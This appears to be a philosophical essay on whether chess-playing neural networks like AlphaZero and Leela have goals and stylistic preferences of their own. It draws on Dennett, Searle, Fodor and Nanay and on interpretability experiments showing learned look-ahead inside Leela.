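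The imitators also developed AlphaZero and Leela's habit of passing up faster wins. They did so because Ruoss and colleagues recorded every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or thirty. AlphaZero's habit had a similar cause, a reward that did not depend on the length of the game. In one game, a network passed up a mate in three and began a mate in five. Without search or any memory of its earlier moves, it could alternate between winning plans and sometimes fail to win at all. The researchers dealt with this by letting Stockfish choose among the network's top moves when all of them looked overwhelming.

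Butlin denies that an imitator of this kind is an agent, even if it copies an agent perfectly. Its moves have instrumental value, which explains why the original system made them, but the imitator's own learning took no account of that value. Butlin therefore considers the claim that the imitator plays a move in order to win to be only an interpretation of the data it learned from.

The difference is clearest when the imitated program is wrong. If Stockfish had overrated knights at the edge of the board, the imitator would have learned to overrate them too, and nothing in its training would have corrected the mistake. If AlphaZero had overrated them, it would have started losing games because of them, and training would have lowered its estimates. AlphaZero also had no other program to limit it, while Ruoss and colleagues note that an imitator is unlikely to become much better than the program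 that supplies its data.

Butlin's verdict still has the uncomfortable consequence that two networks with identical parameters could in principle differ in whether they have goals. If one was trained by self-play and the other by imitation, only the first would have them, even though both would always choose the same moves and respond identically to every experiment on their activations. Butlin accepts that the philosophers' "swampman", an exact replica of an adult that forms by chance in a swamp, would similarly not be an agent at first. Because training has stopped for both networks, the finished AlphaZero is also no more able than the imitator to correct its preferences, so the two differ only in how they were trained.

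A less drastic way to describe the difference leaves open whether the imitator has goals. The imitator has a strategic preference for activity, since it consistently chooses active moves and rates active positions highly. This preference derives from AlphaZero's in Horst's sense, because both programs have it and AlphaZero's having it is part of what caused the imitator to have it. AlphaZero's own preference did not come from any earlier holder, so we can say that the preference originated with AlphaZero.

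Tracing preferences this way can also lead back to people. Ruoss and colleagues explain that the network inside Stockfish 16 learned from the estimates of an earlier version of Stockfish, which used human rules of thumb about chess. If the searchless network favors a pair of bishops, part of the reason may be that Stockfish's programmers did. The inherited view could then be true of an imitator's preference even though nobody programmed that preference into it directly. AlphaZero was not trained on another engine's estimates, so it did not inherit preferences this way.

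### Whether an achievement needs a goal of one's own

Kieval's *Artificial achievements* (2023) makes a related argument about success. Its main example is the 2016 victory of AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, over Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On the philosopher Gwen Bradford's account, an achievement is roughly a difficult process that competently brings about some result. Kieval argues that AlphaGo's victory has the essential features of an achievement in this sense and is directly attributable to AlphaGo itself. Kieval also emphasises that such systems often succeed by novel and insightful means that their designers cannot follow.

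The argument depends on the system's competence. The designers' inability to follow the process is not enough to make the result the system's own, since nobody can follow the tumbling balls in a lottery machine either, and the winning number is not the machine's achievement. AlphaGo, by contrast, won because it evaluated positions well, and it would usually have won again from a different opening. AlphaZero is an even better example, because AlphaGo had learned partly from human games.

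AlphaZero's victories could be its own achievements even if winning is not its own goal. A mountain guide may lead a client up a difficult peak only to earn a fee, and the ascent is still the guide's achievement. The skill, including the choice of route, belongs to the guide. A strategic preference is more like the route than the summit, so Kieval's argument could support AlphaZero's ownership of its style even if its goal of winning came from the designers. But the guide does have some goals, and it is hard to think of an uncontroversial achievement by something that has none. If AlphaZero has no goals, a critic of Kieval can say that its wins show competence but are not achievements.

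Bradford holds that achievements are valuable because they exercise distinctively human capacities, which leads Kieval to suggest that artificial achievements might have no value. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, describes reinforcement learning as the basis for agency in artificial systems, then asks the separate moral question of whether an agent built this way could deserve praise, blame or punishment. Whatever the answer, crediting AlphaZero with its way of winning does not reduce the credit DeepMind's researchers deserve for a method that could discover it.

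## The comparison with goals produced by natural selection

A defender of the inherited view may think that AlphaZero's style is borrowed just because DeepMind designed the procedure that produced it. Dennett answered arguments of this kind in a 1987 essay, "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality", and again in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He argued that they would make human goals borrowed too, because natural selection produced human beings.

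### The robot and the sleeper

Suppose a woman wants to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to spend four hundred years frozen in a capsule. The capsule needs power and protection, and she can't count on her descendants to provide them. She could build a fixed installation on a good site, but it couldn't move if someone decided to run a motorway through it. So she builds a giant robot to house the capsule. The robot can move out of danger and find its own energy and spare parts. Dennett compares the fixed installation to a plant and the robot to an animal.

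The owner will be unconscious, so the robot has to make its own plans. Other sleepers' robots will compete with hers for energy, and hers has to decide quickly which of them to trust. Its main goal is to keep her alive until 2401, and from this it works out further goals that she could not have predicted. Some may occupy it for a century, and some may be mistakes. Another robot might talk it into abandoning her.

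Dennett grants that all the robot's preferences will be the "offspring" of those its owner gave it. Samuel held much the same view of his checkers program, whose apparent intentions he traced back to the programmer's. But Samuel concluded that a machine has no intentions of its own, whereas Dennett's argument goes roughly like this:

1. The owner built the robot only to keep her alive.
2. If something exists only to serve another's ends, all its goals are borrowed, however far its plans depart from what the other wanted.
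3. Human beings exist because natural selection made their ancestors good at preserving and passing on genes.
4. So human goals are borrowed too, from natural selection or from the genes.
5. But people have goals of their own, if anything does.
6. So either the second premise is false, or a borrowed goal can still be one's own.

Dennett calls the second premise "client centrism" when someone applies it to the robot, and he has responded in two ways. In the 1987 essay, he wrote that human intentionality is exactly like the robot's, and so derived. In the 1995 book, he recommended giving up client centrism and accepting that a sophisticated enough robot has real intentionality. On either view, the fact that AlphaZero was built for a purpose does not prove that its preferences are not its own.

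At most, the argument removes one reason for denying that AlphaZero has goals. It gives no reason to think that AlphaZero has any. People also make corkscrews for a purpose, but nobody infers from Dennett's robot that a corkscrew wants to open bottles. Dennett describes two imaginary computers that only store truths and test sentences against them. He considers them agents only in the minimal sense in which a thermostat is one. He credits the robot with more because it deals with a changing world and protects and controls itself.

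In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett recalls his surprise that philosophers dismissed the third premise as too radical, given that biologists do not dispute that bodies are products of a process that tracks the "interests" of genes. He is right about the biology, but the inference that our goals are borrowed is harder to justify, because it treats natural selection as if it were their owner.

### How far training resembles selection

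| | Natural selection | AlphaZero's training |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Surviving descendants | The reward |
| What changes | How common each gene is in a population | The parameters of one network |
| How it changes | Some variants leave fewer descendants than others | Each step adjusts the parameters to lower the loss |
| Typical product | A taste for sweet food | A preference for active pieces |
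| Who intended the success | Nobody | The designers |

A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest. Dennett points out in *Kinds of Minds* that there is a good reason for this, because the chick then gets all the food, but that neither the chick nor anyone else had that reason in mind when the behaviour evolved. He calls such a reason a free-floating rationale. AlphaZero's preference for active pieces probably had one too. If active pieces won games, their success strengthened the preference long before anybody at DeepMind knew the program had it.

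Neither natural selection nor AlphaZero's training is guided by what it will eventually produce. A gene does not spread because it will be useful to the species in a million years, and a training step lowers the loss on some stored positions without regard to how the finished network will play. Dennett observes that natural selection, which has no foresight, has produced beings that have it. AlphaZero's training, by contrast, included some foresight within each game from the start, because people wrote the search that looks ahead and the network learned from its results.

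The comparison between evolved tastes and AlphaZero's style is weaker than the table suggests. People like sugar because ancestors who ate it left more descendants, but nobody estimates their number of descendants when eating a peach. They enjoy the sweetness itself, even when it comes from saccharin. AlphaZero's preference for active pieces seems to be mainly an estimate of the game's result, which is what the reward measures. A person would be more like AlphaZero if they ate the peach because they predicted it would lead to more grandchildren. An evolved taste is a better example of a final goal than AlphaZero's style is. If the comparison helps show that AlphaZero has any goal of its own, that goal is winning.

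### Whether selection has anything to lend

Unlike AlphaZero's designers, natural selection has no intentions. Those who want to keep the distinction between original and derived intentionality can use this difference to reject the fourth step. If selection has no goals, human goals cannot derive their intentionality from it, so they are original.

Searle takes this view in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. He holds that nothing about evolution is normative or teleological, and that Darwin's great contribution was to remove purpose from it. He even denies that the heart has a function, arguing that it has effects and that people call some of them its function because they value them. Dennett replies in his 1993 review of the book that, on this view, the wings of an aeroplane are for flying but the wings of an eagle are not. A biologist who thought eagles' wings were for displaying feathers would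 then be no further from the truth than one who thought they were for flying.

Searle could answer that the second biologist is right about the history, since flying helped the eagle's ancestors survive, even though wings are not *for* anything. But a selected function, in the learned view's sense, requires only that history. Searle would still deny that such a function sets a real standard of success.

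In a 2008 interview that HuffPost quotes, Jerry Fodor doubted that artificial selection could serve as a model for natural selection, because nature has no designer. Harnad, in *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution*, summarises the underlying claim as "only minds can select" and rejects it. In *Deconstructing Dennett's Darwin* (1996), a direct reply to Dennett, Fodor argues that Dennett's assumptions about how minds evolved may be unwarranted, and that the intentionality of minds is in any case a different matter.

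If only minds can select, training did not select AlphaZero's preference for activity, because no designer compared active players with passive ones and kept the active ones. But training responded to what wins, whether or not "select" is the right word. When Tomašev and colleagues let pawns move sideways, AlphaZero learned, without being told, to trade knights and bishops for pawns more readily. Researchers can change the conditions and train AlphaZero again, whereas they usually have to guess how evolution would have gone under other conditions.

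This defense of human goals has a drawback, which is that it also covers some of AlphaZero's preferences. Under Horst's definition, a goal is derivative only if its source has the same goal. Genes do not like sugar, so the human liking for sugar does not derive from them. For the same reason, AlphaZero's preference for activity does not derive from its designers. Its goal of winning does, because they wanted it to win. Nature's lack of intentions therefore distinguishes people from AlphaZero on the goal of winning, but not on style.

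Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, makes the most careful case against Dennett. If someone designs a corkscrew to open bottles, that is enough to explain why it has the function of opening bottles. Natural selection cannot explain the function of a heart so simply, because it acted on the hearts of one's ancestors. The explanation works only if one's own heart is the same type of thing as theirs, and Nanay finds no acceptable way to say what makes it so:

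- If hearts are whatever has the function of pumping blood, the explanation is circular, since it assumes the function it was meant to explain.
- If hearts are whatever has a certain shape, then malformed hearts are not hearts, and a fish's heart is built quite differently from a crocodile's.
- If hearts are whatever descends from earlier hearts through copied genes, then by the same rule an eagle's wing is the same type of thing as an ancient amphibian's foreleg.

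Nanay concludes that a programmer's design is enough to explain a computer's intentionality, while natural selection is not enough to explain a person's. The claim about programmers holds for Deep Blue's bonus for rooks on open files but not for AlphaZero's style. Someone could study everything AlphaZero's designers wrote and still not learn that the program would give up material for activity. By Nanay's own criterion, then, that preference is not derived in the way he thinks a computer's intentionality is. The difficulty about hearts hardly arises here either, because training changed a single list of parameters, and the finished network consists of that list. Nanay does not deny that computers can think. He finds it more promising to argue that their intentionality is not derived in the first place, because some systems acquire impressive abilities without built-in routines.

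### An owner who is awake

Dennett compares his sleeper, who cannot intervene, to the engineers in Houston who had to give the Viking spacecraft autonomy because they were too far away to steer it. AlphaZero's designers could watch the training, stop it, change the reward and start again, none of which natural selection can do on purpose.

The designers' ability to change AlphaZero's preferences gives them responsibilities that natural selection does not have. But being able to change a preference does not mean having it, just as being able to cure a patient's love of gambling with a pill would not make a doctor love gambling.

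The sleeping owner also matters to Dennett's argument because, once the robot has abandoned her for some other cause, it is hard to keep saying that its goals are really hers. AlphaZero never abandons its designers' goals in this way, because it can't be argued out of winning and its way of winning doesn't conflict with anything they wanted.

*Kinds of Minds* describes a simpler machine that is a closer match to AlphaZero. A robot pushes a trolley round a supermarket with a note telling it to buy a half gallon of milk only if that costs less than two quarts. The engineers may have written this rule themselves, in which case its meaning derives directly from them. Or they may have made the robot sensitive to costs in many ways and let it work out the rule from experience. It might later decide that the rule was not cost-effective and buy quarts, which are easier to carry, whatever they cost.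 Dennett thinks that the more of this work the robot does, the better its claim to be the "author" of its meanings.

AlphaZero's preference for activity came about in the second way. Unlike the shopping robot, however, the finished AlphaZero can no longer change its preferences. Dennett thinks a system's readiness to deal with novelty is more important than its history. This is partly a reply to Dretske, who had suggested to him that an artefact might acquire original intentionality but could not have it when new. By Dennett's standard, AlphaZero does well with new board positions, but somebody has to retrain it to handle a new rule.

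### Whether goals require needs

The survival robot needs energy and repairs, and it stops working if its plans fail. Nothing similar depends on AlphaZero's games. Some philosophers think that a system must have needs to have purposes of its own. Hans Jonas, for example, argued that a living thing must constantly take in and use material from its surroundings to go on existing, so what happens to it matters to it. On this view, a machine that merely steers towards a target has no such stake in reaching it. An organism's purposes are its own, on the same view, because they belong to its effort to keep itself going, and neither a designer nor a learning history can replace that effort.

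AlphaZero does not meet this condition. Even in training, winning did not help preserve it. It played against itself, so every win was also a loss, and newer versions replaced older ones whatever the result. Training preserved the preferences that led to good results without preserving any player that needed them.

One objection is that people have many goals that meet no need, including winning at chess. A defender of the condition can reply that people with these goals still have needs, and that a creature without any would have no basis for developing such interests.

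To test the condition, suppose AlphaZero ran on a machine that received electricity for every game it won and shut down after a run of losses. AlphaZero would then need to win to keep running. But its network, search and moves would be unchanged, and it seems odd that rewiring the power supply could turn someone else's preference into AlphaZero's own. Jonas's followers have a good answer, which is that an organism produces and repairs its own body, whereas this machine would only receive power for winning. That answer makes the condition much harder for any program to meet. It also makes the condition seem more like a test of whether anything matters to whoever has the preference than a test of whose preference it is.

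Dennett can accept much of this, since he cites the robot's skill at protecting itself as one reason to take its intentionality seriously. His argument therefore supports the case for AlphaZero less strongly than the case for the robot.

### A sheepdog and three sisters

Breeding falls between natural selection and programming. In *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, Dennett (1990) notes that breeders, unlike nature, have the goal of the process in mind. He imagines sending Martian biologists a laying hen, a Pekingese, a barn swallow and a cheetah, and asking which ones breeders had shaped. The Martians might notice that the hen neglects her eggs, but they might also mistake the swallow for a pet because it likes to nest in buildings. Every biologist he consulted agreed that artificial selection leaves no sure marks.

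Border collies herd sheep by crouching and staring at them. One breeder might admire the crouch and breed only from dogs that have it. Another might never watch the dogs work and breed from whichever ones bring in the most sheep by evening. After many generations, both would have collies that crouch and stare, and the two groups of dogs would be equally keen to do it. The first breeder wanted dogs that crouch, as Deep Blue's programmers wanted rooks on open files. AlphaZero's designers are in much the same position as the second breeder, who wanted sheep brought in.

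In both kennels the preference is the dog's, though only the first breeder has a matching one. Anyone who thinks that the first breeder's intention makes the crouching less the dog's own has to say that two indistinguishable dogs differ in whose wish they are acting on. It is simpler to say that a preference can belong to one agent and still result from another's plans. But there is separate evidence that dogs want things, since they eat, get frustrated and whine at the gate, and AlphaZero offers no evidence of that kind.

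László Polgár, a Hungarian teacher, believed that geniuses are made, not born. To prove it, he educated his daughters Susan, Sofia and Judit at home, with chess as the main subject. Judit became a grandmaster at 15, in 1991, younger than anyone before her, and later reached the world's top ten. Her father wanted her to excel at chess before she could want it herself, and he caused her to want it. Most people would still say that the wish to win was hers when she played.

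Judit's style is an even clearer case. She became famous for sharp attacking play, while Susan was known as the more positional player, although they had the same father and much the same lessons. He may have influenced Judit's taste without meaning to. He collected thousands of chess problems, most of them short checkmates, and growing up with those could teach a child to look for attacks. That influence would be a cause of her preference, as DeepMind's settings may be a cause of AlphaZero's, but it would not make the preference his.

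Judit Polgár could ask herself whether she liked the life her father had planned for her, and she retired from competitive chess in 2014. AlphaZero can't question its preferences or give up the game, which is a reason to say that she endorsed her goals in a way that it cannot. But this doesn't show that AlphaZero has no preferences of its own, because a border collie wants to herd sheep even though it can't question its upbringing either.

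## The argument that observers project the preferences

Many people doubt that AlphaZero wants anything, though they would readily say that a border collie whining at a gate wants to get at the sheep. On the view that observers project the preferences, AlphaZero has none, and "it likes active pieces" is just a convenient way to describe its moves. People do talk this way about things that have no preferences. Drivers complain that a car hates cold mornings without believing that it feels hatred.

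### As-if wants and the intentional stance

Searle and Dennett both seem to support the view that observers project the preferences, but for different reasons. For Searle, a program's wants are only as-if, like the thirst of a dry lawn. We may predict the program's moves very well by attributing wants to it, but that would not make the wants real.

To take what Dennett calls the intentional stance towards something is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. His physical stance instead predicts a thing's behaviour from its physical make-up. Nobody could predict AlphaZero's next move by following the electrons in its processors, but anyone who assumes that it knows the rules and wants to win can predict that it will not give its queen away for nothing. Dennett holds that a system has whatever goals best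 predict its behaviour, with no further requirement.

Dennett (1993), in *Back from the Drawing Board*, denies that this is just projection that happens to predict well. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore had objected that if beliefs exist only by interpretation, creatures do not really have them, so beliefs cannot help creatures survive. Dennett answers by comparing beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a point that people calculate, and nobody will ever find one by taking a boat apart, but a low one still keeps a sailing boat from capsizing.

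The stars of Cassiopeia are a better example of projection. They form a W only when seen from our region of space, and knowing about the W does not help predict what the stars will do. The projection view is right about AlphaZero if its preferences are like the W, and Dennett's is right if they are like the boat's centre of gravity. Searle could accept the comparison with the boat and still deny that AlphaZero wants anything.

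Dennett's view has a consequence that some people find hard to accept. He recommends naming a person's belief by looking for the proposition that comes closest to what the person can do. AlphaZero's preference for active pieces might equally be a preference for restricting the opponent's pieces. If both descriptions predicted its play equally well in every possible position, Dennett would say there was nothing left to find out about which preference it had.

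### The queen that came out early

Dennett's best-known chess example comes from his essay "A Cure for the Common Code" (page 107 of *Brainstorms*, 1978). The designer of a chess program had complained to him that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But Dennett points out that the program, which represented many other things explicitly, contained no statement that it should get its queen out early.

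Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, quotes the passage in full and describes several ways in which a program could get such a habit:

- The program contains an instruction to bring the queen out early, and simply carries it out.
- The program considers its least valuable pieces first and turns to the queen only if it finds no good move with the others. Its scoring rewards aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening, so it turns to the queen too soon.
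- The program tries to control the centre with poor tactics. Good opponents exploit them until only the queen can protect its knights. Cummins remarks that in this case the early queen move is really the opponent's goal.

The designer's complaint would apply to all three programs, but they would not play alike against every opponent. A weak opponent would not know how to exploit the poor tactics, so the program that uses them might not bring its queen out early. "It thinks it should get its queen out early" therefore predicts that program's play less well than that of the program with the instruction. Even without seeing the code, an observer could discover that the description was partly a projection.

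Cummins denies that even the program with the instruction believes it should bring its queen out. A rubber band stretches when someone pulls it, but it has no belief about stretching. A belief has to be usable as a premise in reasoning and open to correction by evidence. The program's record of the pieces' positions meets at least the first condition, but the instruction about the queen meets neither.

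Fodor's objection goes further (*Psychosemantics*, 1987, pages 20 to 25). According to Chandler's *On Being Inexplicit* (2000), Fodor holds that a belief or desire requires an internal representation that has the same content and helps to cause the behaviour, a view he sums up as "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". People also speak of beliefs where there is no such representation, but Fodor compares this to calling impure water "water". The H₂O quenches the thirst, and the word applies to the impurities only by extension. On Fodor's view, the designer's remark cannot explain why the queen comes out if nothing in the program represents getting the queen out early.

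Chandler tries to defend the explanation by calling the program's habit a tacit desire. Roughly, a system tacitly desires an outcome if its behaviour has the function of bringing that outcome about and no internal state has the function of producing the behaviour. This excludes planets, whose motion follows Kepler's laws but has no function. But the definition fits the early queen move poorly, because in two of Cummins's three versions the move is an accident that no designer intended. AlphaZero's preference for activity is a better candidate, since training probably preserved it because it won games.

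As with the queen program, people can predict AlphaZero's play by describing it as preferring active pieces, though no line of its code mentions them. But the queen program's moves follow from rules that programmers wrote, so someone could trace them through the code, while AlphaZero has no such rules about activity. Another difference is that evidence could correct AlphaZero's preference during training.

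The most important difference for Fodor's objection is that AlphaZero's network may represent what the preference is about. The concept probes could decode mobility from its activations. Experiments could establish whether such a state also helps to cause the moves.

### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice between stances into a calculation that uses only a system's behaviour. A device description is a rule that gives an output for each input. An agent description is a goal, together with the assumption that the system usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. If the two kinds of description start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

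P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability of the observed behaviour, averaged over all the agent descriptions, and D is the same average over the device descriptions.

The researchers tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle can be described as a device that chooses its next step based on what is in front of it and which way it last moved, or as an agent that wants to reach one of the balloons. Both descriptions allow for some mistakes.

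When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, A was e^−11.31 and D was e^−18.16. The ratio D/A is therefore e^−6.85, or about 0.001, which makes the probability of an agent about 99.9%. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one in favour of a device. The test does not require perfect play, since it still identified an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away.

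The answer depends on which descriptions the observer includes. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, although an onlooker might say that it wanted to avoid walls. The calculation did not include that goal, because the four balloons were the only goals on the list. A triangle that moved at random was also classified as a device, with a probability of 92%, because the calculation picks the better of two descriptions even when both are poor.

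Orseau and colleagues also mention AlphaGo's policy network. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. They did not calculate a probability for this case, and the example concerns winning, not style.

The same approach could test a strategic preference by comparing "it wants to win" with "it wants to win and likes active pieces". In the most general version of the theory, every extra bit in a description halves its initial probability. Suppose that the words about active pieces cost 20 bits, and consider only positions in which two moves are equally good but one is more active. The shorter description gives each move a probability of 50%. If AlphaZero chooses the active move 80% of the time, and the longer description predicts this, its average gain per position is

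0.8 · log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits

The longer description then makes up for its extra length after about 72 positions. If AlphaZero chose the active move only 55% of the time, it would take about 2,800 positions. (All these figures are invented.) If a preference didn't help predict moves, including it would never make up for the extra length, and there would be no reason to attribute it.

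However, a device description can account for the same behaviour with a rule such as "if two moves are equally good, play the more active one". In the general version, a device description can contain a complete planner, so an observer can redescribe any agent as a device by making the description longer by a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues discuss reducing this problem by also counting the computing time that a description needs. AlphaZero's behaviour can justify attributing a preference for activity to it, but is weak evidence of whether that preference is a liking or a habit.

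### Whether relative means unreal

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this kind of dependence on the observer is unavoidable. They start from a common definition of an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to reach that goal. Whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice that somebody has to make first. They call the set of these choices a reference frame.

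An observer can draw AlphaZero's boundary around the network alone, around the network and the search, or around the training procedure as well. Jebari and Lundborg's argument about the origin of desires depends on this choice. Whether AlphaZero is the source of its moves depends on which causes the observer includes. The finished program adapts if responding to each new position counts as adapting, but not if adapting requires changing how it responds.

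Goals are the hardest part, because any behaviour fits some goal. Abel and colleagues describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, and one could say that doing so is its goal. They also mention a standard result about inferring rewards from behaviour, which is that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with whatever a system does, since no action is then better than any other. Something besides the behaviour has to exclude such empty goals.

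Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. They themselves suggest, following Dennett, that one might choose frames by how well they predict or explain. A frame in which a rock is trying to convince everybody that it is a rock would do badly by that standard. Abel and colleagues also present their case as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work.

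Something can be relative and still be real. A passenger walking forward through a moving train may be travelling at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the train and 105 relative to the track, and both speeds are real. Similarly, once someone has decided what counts as part of AlphaZero and what counts as a goal, the facts about AlphaZero determine which preferences it has.

The comparison with speed is imperfect, because physics has a rule for converting speeds between frames and nobody has one for agency. If two frames predicted AlphaZero's play equally well, but it had a preference in only one of them and nothing connected the two results, the view that observers project the preferences would look much stronger. Abel and colleagues do not describe such a case for strategic preferences.

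The freedom to draw boundaries also does little to help the inherited view. One can draw the boundary around DeepMind and AlphaZero together and attribute the preference for activity to the pair. But the pair could have that preference because of AlphaZero alone, so attributing it to the pair doesn't show that it belongs to DeepMind.

### Look-ahead inside Leela

The claim that there are only moves is also a claim about what is inside the program, and researchers have tested something close to it in Leela. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's policy network without its tree search. The network produces its output in a single pass, so any look-ahead must happen inside it.

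They used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. The network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. If it looks ahead, the activations for h4 should matter to its choice of the knight move, even though the rook will not reach h4 until White's next turn.

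To test this, the researchers altered each puzzle slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that Leela no longer favoured the same first move. They ran the network on both positions, then ran it on the original again with the activations for one square in one layer replaced by those from the altered position. This is called activation patching. If Leela's confidence in the right move drops, the original activations contained information that the network was using.

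They measured the drop in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right move. A drop of 1.88 lowers a probability of 50% to 13%, and a drop of 1.5 lowers it to 18%.

| What the researchers changed | Drop in the log odds of the right move |
|---|---|
| Activations for the square of the player's next move (h4 in the example), in layer 10 | 1.88 on average |
| Activations for whichever unrelated square mattered most, in layer 10 | 0.55 on average |
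| One connection from the square of the next move to the square of the first | More than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles |
| Connections that trace where the piece could go after the next move | At least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles |

The connections in the last two rows belong to attention heads, the parts of the network that pass information between squares. One head has 4,096 connections, and cutting the one in the third row did far more damage than cutting the other 4,095 together. Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece. If the next move was a rook move, blocking information from its square had a large effect in the rook heads but little effect in the knight and bishop heads.

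The researchers also trained a probe, which identified the square of the player's next move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 15% on an untrained network. They chose puzzles that require looking ahead, so they do not claim that Leela does it in every position. They also could not say exactly how the network does it.

### Why interventions are better evidence than probes

Like the concept probes, a probe for future moves can find information that the network never uses. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that probes could read the opponent's expected replies from Leela's network, but patching the squares of those replies had no significant direct effect unless the player's own moves used the same squares.

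Interventions have weaknesses too. A network may hold the same information in several places, so removing it from one changes little. A large enough change may also damage the network in ways unrelated to the information. This is why it matters that Jenner and colleagues compared their results with the effects of changing other squares and heads.

The best evidence comes from changing a network in ways predicted to have a specific effect. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this with a newer Leela network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They broke the network's activations down into features, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as a square that an enemy rook defends.

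In the position they examined most closely, White can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. Leela's policy output gave this move only 28.8% and gave a pawn capture 35.8%. A black rook on f7 defends the knight next to it on g7, but not the pawn beyond the knight on h7. The researchers copied the feature for rook defence from g7 to h7, as if the rook also defended the pawn. The probability of the queen capture fell to 9.3%, as one would expect if the network now treated h7 as defended.

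They also found that White's own pawn on g2, which has no obvious connection with the checkmate, was lowering the probability Leela gave it. When the researchers removed the pawn from the board, the probability rose to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn in place but switching off the network's internal feature that registers it had almost the same effect, raising the probability to 90.6%. An observer who was only projecting human reasons onto Leela would be unlikely to have thought of the g2 pawn.

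### How far the look-ahead goes

Cruz extended the work on look-ahead to the player's third and fourth moves. Patching showed that these later moves can affect the choice of the first, although the fourth seems to be near the limit of how far the network looks ahead. The effects vary widely with the type of position, and some attention heads respond mainly when checkmate is near.

Cruz also tested Leela on 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which Leela gave a probability of about one half. When Cruz disrupted the square of a later move in one line, Leela often became more likely to start the other line. This suggests that the network compares continuations, a possibility Jenner and colleagues had not tested. But Cruz could not determine whether it really plans or has learned sophisticated patterns.

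The network can look ahead successfully and still not play the move it has found. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the puzzles in which Leela finds the right move in a middle layer and then drops it. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. In 61.6% of them, cutting the one connection that Jenner and colleagues had identified had a larger effect than cutting all the others in the same head. A tendency towards safe play then overrode the result in the last layers.

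Their test of this tendency is the closest anyone has come to intervening on a chess network's style. They made Leela give less weight to threats, using a change they calculated from ordinary positions, not from puzzles. They chose the strength of the change on half of a general set of puzzles and tested it on the other half, where it raised the share Leela solved from 88.6% to 92.4%.

However, the change was not very precise and probably affected more than caution. It also enabled Leela to solve about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, and made it fail some that it had previously solved. At least one other concept also improved the results.

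### What would count for or against projection

The view that observers project AlphaZero's preference for activity would be right if attributing the preference predicted nothing beyond the statistics of past moves. A table of how often AlphaZero had played each kind of move would then predict its play just as well, and the attribution would fail in any position the table did not cover. The view would be hard to defend if the attribution predicted play in new kinds of positions, and if changing a state inside the network changed the play as the attribution implied.

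Researchers could test this by estimating from ordinary games how much mobility AlphaZero accepts in exchange for a pawn, then checking whether the same rate predicts its choices when the pieces start on shuffled squares. They could also strengthen the activations that track mobility. If AlphaZero has a preference for mobility, it should then give up pawns for open lines more readily, but still take a free queen and find a simple checkmate. If it just played worse, or if a random change to the activations had the same effect, the experiment would provide no evidence of a preference.

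Nobody seems to have run this test on AlphaZero. Leela's caution passes part of it, because a change based on ordinary positions altered its play in puzzles in the predicted direction. So at least in Leela, some descriptions of style correspond to something in the system that helps produce its moves.

### Causes that are not wants

A seedling bends towards the light because a growth hormone collects on its shaded side. Adding hormone to one side of the stem can make it bend the other way. The cause is real and internal, and intervening on it has the predicted effect, but few people would conclude that the seedling wants light. Searle does not deny that programs have internal causes, so he can likewise accept every experiment on Leela, and better ones of the same kind, and still say that its wants are only as-if.

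Fodor's requirement is easier to test, and Leela partly meets it. The network has internal states that represent defended squares and future moves, and these states help cause its choices. But they resemble beliefs about the board rather than desires. A preference for activity would lie in how much such states affect the network's outputs, which depends on its parameters. In Cummins's terms, the network would carry out the preference without representing it, like the program with the instruction about its queen. Fodor would presumably conclude that Leela has no such desire.

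That conclusion seems too strict for matters of style. A club player may favour active positions for years without realising it until a coach goes through her games and tells her. The coach has discovered her preference rather than created it, although the player had no representation of it before. If so, the lack of a representation cannot show that AlphaZero has no preference for activity. But nobody doubts that the club player wants things, so her case does not show that AlphaZero does.

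Experiments on a network's internals also cannot reveal how it learned. The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied learned to match the search results of an earlier network instead of learning from its own games, so on Butlin's account it might be an imitator and not an agent.
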